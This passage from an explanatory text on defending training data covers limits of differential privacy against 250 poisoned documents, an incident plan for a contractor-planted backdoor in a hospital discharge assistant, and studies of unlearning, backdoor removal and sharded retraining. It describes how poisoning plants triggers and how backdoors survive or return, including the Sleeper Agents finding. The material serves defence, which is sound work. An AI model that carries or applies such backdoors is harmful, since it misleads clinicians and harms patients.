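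Secure aggregation does not protect the total of the clinics' updates. If eleven of twelve clinics pooled their updates, they could subtract them from the total and find the twelfth clinic's update. The finished model can also reveal patients' data. If the clinics want differential privacy, they therefore also need to add noise.

Which protection should come first depends on whom the clinics trust. If their contract already lets the hospital group see patient data, hiding the updates from the group brings little benefit and removes its main check for poisoning. If the clinics are competitors, or an outside company owns the server, secure aggregation is more valuable.

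### Why privacy training does not stop 250 poisoned documents

Differential privacy limits the influence of any one record, so it also protects against poisoning when only one record is poisoned. If a model trained on clean data would have a certain backdoor with a probability of one in a million, then at ε = 2 one poisoned record can raise that probability to at most 7.4 in a million, plus δ.

For k poisoned records, the factor grows from e^ε to e^(kε), and δ grows too:

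| Poisoned records | Factor at ε = 2 | Highest possible chance of the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 0.0007% |
| 5 | about 22,000 | 2.2% |
| 7 | about 1.2 million | No useful limit |
| 250 | about 10²¹⁷ | No useful limit |

The guarantee falls far short of covering an attack with the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed. Keeping the factor at 7.4 for all 250 together would mean setting ε to 0.008 for each document, which would require adding so much noise that the model would learn almost nothing.

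Private training may still weaken a backdoor in practice, because clipping limits the effect of each poisoned example and noise obscures faint patterns. But it may fail against 250 documents that teach the same response, since they resemble the widely repeated facts that a private model can learn. To find out, the group would have to plant harmless backdoors and measure the attack success rate, as it does for its detectors.

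Treating each contributor as one unit gives a stronger guarantee against an insider. All 150 examples from a dishonest contractor would then count as a single record, and the factor would stay at 7.4. But with a limit of 150 examples each, the hospital's 3,000 examples could come from as few as 20 contractors. Adding enough noise to hide one contractor's examples would also hide most of what the model could learn from the other 19. The approach is more realistic for a company that collects feedback from millions of users.

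## Responding when contaminated or sensitive data is found

Bad data can get past every control, so an organisation needs a plan for when someone discovers it after a model has been trained. Suppose a clinician notices, six months after release, that the hospital group's discharge assistant recommends one brand of painkiller whenever a record mentions a particular ward. Staff find the same pairing in several example summaries, all written by one contractor.

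### Seven steps

1. *Preserve evidence.* Staff copy the model, the training data, the logs and the prompts that exposed the fault to read-only storage, then hash the copies. A team that retrains first may destroy the only proof of who planted the examples. If the problem is sensitive data, staff should keep as little of it as they can and set a date for deleting it. Some material is illegal to possess, so they should ask the authorities before copying it.
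2. *Restrict the model.* The group switches off the assistant, or at least its medicine recommendations, while doctors write those parts themselves.
3. *Trace the data.* Staff list every dataset version that contains the contractor's work and every model trained on those versions.
4. *Estimate the harm.* If the clinics have sent 40,000 letters and 1 per cent mention the ward, doctors have 400 letters to check. With an attack success rate of 75 per cent, they can expect about 300 to contain the planted advice. For leaked notes, the group counts the patients affected, tests whether an attacker could extract the notes, and lists everyone who had access to the model.
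5. *Choose a remedy.* The choice depends on when the bad data entered training and whether staff have found all of it.
6. *Retest.* Staff repeat the tests that exposed the fault, then the full acceptance and inversion tests.
7. *Notify.* The group tells the clinics, affected patients, regulators and anyone else who uses the same data which versions to stop using.

Notification is the last step because the group needs facts to report, but a legal deadline may fall before the group has fixed the problem. Under EU data protection law, an organisation must inform the regulator within 72 hours of learning of a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk.

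Published frameworks give limited help with the second and fifth steps. In *When AI Fails, What Works?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) found explicit responses in 6,893 of 9,705 news articles about AI incidents. About 40 per cent of the labels they assigned to those responses fell outside the taxonomy by Saeri and colleagues. One of the categories they added covers corrective actions and restrictions on systems. The articles record what organisations did, but they don't establish that the responses worked.

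### How missing lineage makes a small fault expensive

Suppose pretraining took 30 days and fine-tuning took half a day. Staff use the contractor's code to find 150 examples, and the lineage record shows that these entered one version of the fine-tuning set but never reached the pretraining corpus. The group can therefore keep its base model, delete the examples and repeat only the fine-tuning.

Without those records, staff cannot tell which other examples the contractor wrote, whether a colleague copied them into the pretraining data, or which saved checkpoint is clean. The only safe course is to discard the base model and repeat all 30.5 days of training, 61 times as much work. The group would also have to withdraw any other model built on that base.

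### Returning to a checkpoint or retraining

Restoring an earlier checkpoint is the quickest remedy, provided the group saved one. It removes the bad data's influence completely if the checkpoint predates that data. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, explain that each training update depends on all the earlier ones, so nobody can simply subtract one sample's effect afterwards.

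A rollback suits the contractor's examples, which arrived at fine-tuning, but it is almost useless against poison scattered through pretraining. If 250 poisoned documents appear at random points, the first will on average turn up after about 0.4 per cent of training (1/251), so the last clean checkpoint would contain very little worth keeping.

Retraining without the bad data also removes its influence, provided staff have identified all of it. They can identify all of it when a patient withdraws a note, but after a poisoning attack they may have found only some of the manipulated data. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports experiments in which attackers had manipulated 1 per cent of the training data. Retraining failed to remove the harmful effects even when developers knew 80 per cent of the manipulated samples. Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, also warn that any poison left in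 the data puts the trigger back into the new model.

The harm from missing some planted documents depends on how many the attacker planted. If staff find 80 per cent of 250, the 50 that remain are too few for the backdoor that Souly and colleagues tested. If the attacker planted 1,250, the same search leaves 250, which is enough. Staff should therefore look for samples that share a contributor, source or phrase with the ones they found, and remove the whole source if they are unsure they have found them all.

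### Clean training and targeted fine-tuning

Another option, which takes less computing power, is to continue training on clean data in the hope that this removes the influence of the bad data. Pawelczyk and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested this along with seven other methods. They poisoned 1.5 to 2.5 per cent of the training data for a small image classifier and for a GPT-2 model fine-tuned to classify film reviews. They gave each method a complete list of the poisoned samples, which few real defenders would have, and up to 10 per cent of the computing power used in the original training.

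Clean training repaired general damage well. After one attack cut the image classifier's accuracy to 69.6 per cent, clean training raised it to 86.7 per cent, compared with 89.2 per cent for retraining. But clean training typically failed against targeted poisoning, even when accuracy stayed high, so a team that checked only accuracy would think the model had recovered.

Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons why the unlearning methods they tested failed to remove the effects of poisoned data. Poisoned samples move the model's parameters further than ordinary samples do, and they move them in a direction that training on clean samples hardly affects. The evidence for both reasons comes from much simpler models than the ones in the main tests.

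Targeted fine-tuning works better when staff know the trigger. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, studied six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and up to eight backdoors each. To remove a backdoor, they trained the model on about 84 million more tokens. In 1 per cent of the samples, ordinary text followed the trigger, which taught the model to ignore it. The same amount of training on clean text alone left the backdoors working.

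Removing one backdoor sometimes disabled others. Training Llama 3.1 8B to ignore a trigger that switched it to German also stopped a different trigger from switching it to French. However, backdoors that produced a fixed sentence mostly survived the removal of other kinds. Bouger and colleagues propose that defenders plant harmless backdoors and then remove them, in the hope of disabling unknown ones. Every trigger they inserted consisted of three unusual words, so the models may have learned to ignore that pattern, and a trigger made of an ordinary ward name might survive.

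The hospital knows the trigger, so it could use this method as a stopgap. It should still retrain the model, because adversarial training in the *Sleeper Agents* experiments sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely.

### What unlearning removes

Machine unlearning alters a trained model so that it acts as if it had not seen certain data. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that the term should have a strict meaning. Let D be the training set and F the part to forget. Unlearning succeeds if the altered model is nearly indistinguishable from a model trained from scratch on D without F:

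distance(altered model, model trained on D without F) ≤ τ

Here τ is a small tolerance, and the comparison covers the range of models that random choices in training could produce. Many methods sold as unlearning only suppress outputs. A model that refuses every question about a patient would get a perfect score of zero on a test that counts leaked answers, but a model retrained without that patient's data might answer some of those questions from general medical knowledge. A score of zero can therefore mean that the model retains the information but doesn't output it.

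None of the eight unlearning methods that Pawelczyk and colleagues tested could remove every kind of poison. Gradient ascent, which reverses the training updates for the samples to be removed, reduced targeted poisoning in the image classifier but not in GPT-2. Most methods nevertheless passed a standard membership inference test. The researchers revealed the failure by adding random noise to some training samples and recording it. After unlearning, they could still detect the influence of that noise in the model's gradients.

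*MUBox* (2025), a benchmark for unlearning, also found that success against poisoning varied greatly with the attack and its setting. One method could no longer maintain an image classifier's accuracy when the number of poisoned samples rose from 2,500 to 5,000. According to *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026), existing methods also get worse quickly when developers have identified fewer than 80 per cent of the manipulated samples.

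Some results are more encouraging. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports that Selective Synaptic Dampening, which weakens the parameters most important to the samples listed for removal, removed a simple backdoor when developers knew only 10 per cent of the manipulated data. Schoepf and Foster's improved version reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68 to 1.41 per cent. But the original method was one of the eight that Pawelczyk and colleagues tested against other attacks, so success against one backdoor is weak evidence that a method will work against others.

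Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025), in *Subtract the Corruption*, dispense with the original training data. They fine-tune the damaged model briefly on a small set of samples with the same kind of corruption, which makes the fault worse. They then move the parameters the opposite way:

repaired model = damaged model − α × (worsened model − damaged model)

The multiplier α sets the size of the correction. The method nearly eliminated backdoor attacks in the paper's tests, with little loss of accuracy. A defender has to know enough about the fault to reproduce it, as the hospital does with its ward name.

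Attackers can also exploit the unlearning process. *Forgetting to Forget* (2025) describes how a poisoned list of data to forget can plant a backdoor that restores the supposedly forgotten content. The group should therefore screen deletion requests as it would new training data.

### Content that comes back

Companies often round a model's parameters to fewer bits so that it runs on cheaper hardware, a process called quantisation. Rounding can erase the small changes that unlearning made, restoring removed knowledge without anyone attacking the model or showing it the data again. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) reports that, in one set of tests on news articles, unlearned models kept about 13 per cent of the original model's knowledge of the material, but about 54 per cent after 4-bit quantisation.

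Newer methods resist this better. *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent recovery after quantisation, although 4-bit quantisation made the models somewhat less useful. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) also claims robustness, but its results are mixed. After 4-bit quantisation, its score for remembered knowledge (lower is better) fell on books but rose from 19.4 to 28.8 on news.

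Further fine-tuning can also restore removed knowledge. In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026), models treated with three common unlearning methods quickly recovered the removed material when researchers trained them on it again. A newer method slowed the recovery but did not match retraining.

Staff should therefore test an altered model in the form the clinics will run, including any quantisation. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), which evaluates unlearning in models that handle images and text, adds further controls. If quantisation changes answers about the removed notes, staff should check whether answers change as much for similar notes that were kept. They should also fine-tune the altered model and a retrained model on related material for the same length of time. If the altered model relearns the removed content faster than the retrained one, it probably still holds traces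 of that content. If a language model is too expensive to retrain, the group could make this comparison on a small copy, though the result might not apply to the full model.

### Sharded training

Sharded training reduces the computation needed to delete data later by limiting which parts of a system each sample can affect. In SISA, a version by Bourtoule and colleagues, the developer splits the data into shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' answers, much as in the voting defence by Levine and Feizi. The developer also adds each shard's data in slices and saves a checkpoint before each new slice. To delete a sample, the developer retrains only the model for its shard, starting from the checkpoint saved before the sample's slice.

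Bourtoule and colleagues used 20 shards of 50 slices each. On shopping records, handling eight deletion requests was 4.63 times faster than full retraining, and accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs, handling 39 requests was only 1.36 times faster, and the model's top five guesses included the correct label 19.45 percentage points less often. Starting from an already trained model reduced such losses to about 2 points. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) uses SISA to remove whole classes from image models. Like the voting defence, SISA would be expensive to run with language models.

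Suppose a system has 20 equal shards. If all the data from a bad source is in one shard, the group retrains 1/20 of the system, or 5 per cent. If *k* bad documents are scattered at random, the expected share to retrain is 1 − 0.95ᵏ:

| Scattered documents | Expected share of shards to retrain |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 60 | 95% |
| 250 | More than 99.99% |

With 250 documents, the chance that at least one shard stays clean is about 1 in 18,500. The table is also consistent with Bourtoule and colleagues' finding that sharding saves time only when the number of deletion requests is less than three times the number of shards, which here means fewer than 60 requests.

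The group should therefore assign data to shards by source. Bourtoule and colleagues recommend something similar for privacy, grouping samples that people are likely to ask to have deleted. The same retraining calculation applies to poisoning, although they did not design SISA for it. Putting a doubtful source in the last of 50 slices would reduce the retraining to about 0.2 per cent of the total, but no clean data would follow it to weaken a backdoor.

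Sharding by website would not contain an attacker who posts comments on thousands of sites. If the extraction software separates comments from articles, the developer can put all the comments in one shard. For fine-tuning, the hospital could train a separate adapter on each source. If a source turns out to be bad, the hospital can discard that adapter, as long as it has not merged the adapters.

### Copies already in circulation

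Replacing the assistant does not remove the old version from the twelve clinics, and an attacker who has both versions may be able to extract more data. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* (2025) tested this on a small language model with questions about invented authors. The approximate extraction success rate was 7 per cent with the original model alone and 0.5 per cent with a model retrained without the data. With both models, it was 12 per cent, because the differences between them helped reveal the removed data. Even perfect retraining could therefore expose a patient who has withdrawn more than before, unless the clinics delete the old version first.

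The withdrawal of LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion links to captioned images, shows how hard a recall can be. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the list included more than 1,000 links to confirmed child sexual abuse material. LAION, the German non-profit that maintained the list, took it offline. In August 2024, LAION released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection organisations and the Stanford team. LAION found the matches by comparing hashes, so it did not have to view the images.

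New users got a safer dataset, and people with old copies could compare the two lists and delete the entries missing from the new one. LAION could not make them do so, and the new list did not change models already trained on the old one, such as the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. The company Runway removed its copy of that model from the model-sharing site Hugging Face in August 2024, according to the Associated Press, but people who had downloaded it could keep using and sharing it.

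Regulators can order a company to delete its models. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled a case against Everalbum, the maker of a photo-storage app. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about face recognition and had kept photos after people deactivated their accounts. Everalbum had used some users' photos to develop face recognition technology for business customers. The order required the company to delete the retained photos, face data it had derived without users' express consent, and any models or algorithms it had developed with users' photos.

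The order required Everalbum to delete the models as well as the data, so the company could not keep the benefit by deleting only the photos. But the order applied to Everalbum, and did not itself require customers to delete software they had already received. The hospital has a similar problem with its clinics. Before it sends out the first version, it needs a signed contract that obliges each clinic to stop using a withdrawn model, delete every copy and confirm in writing that it has done so.
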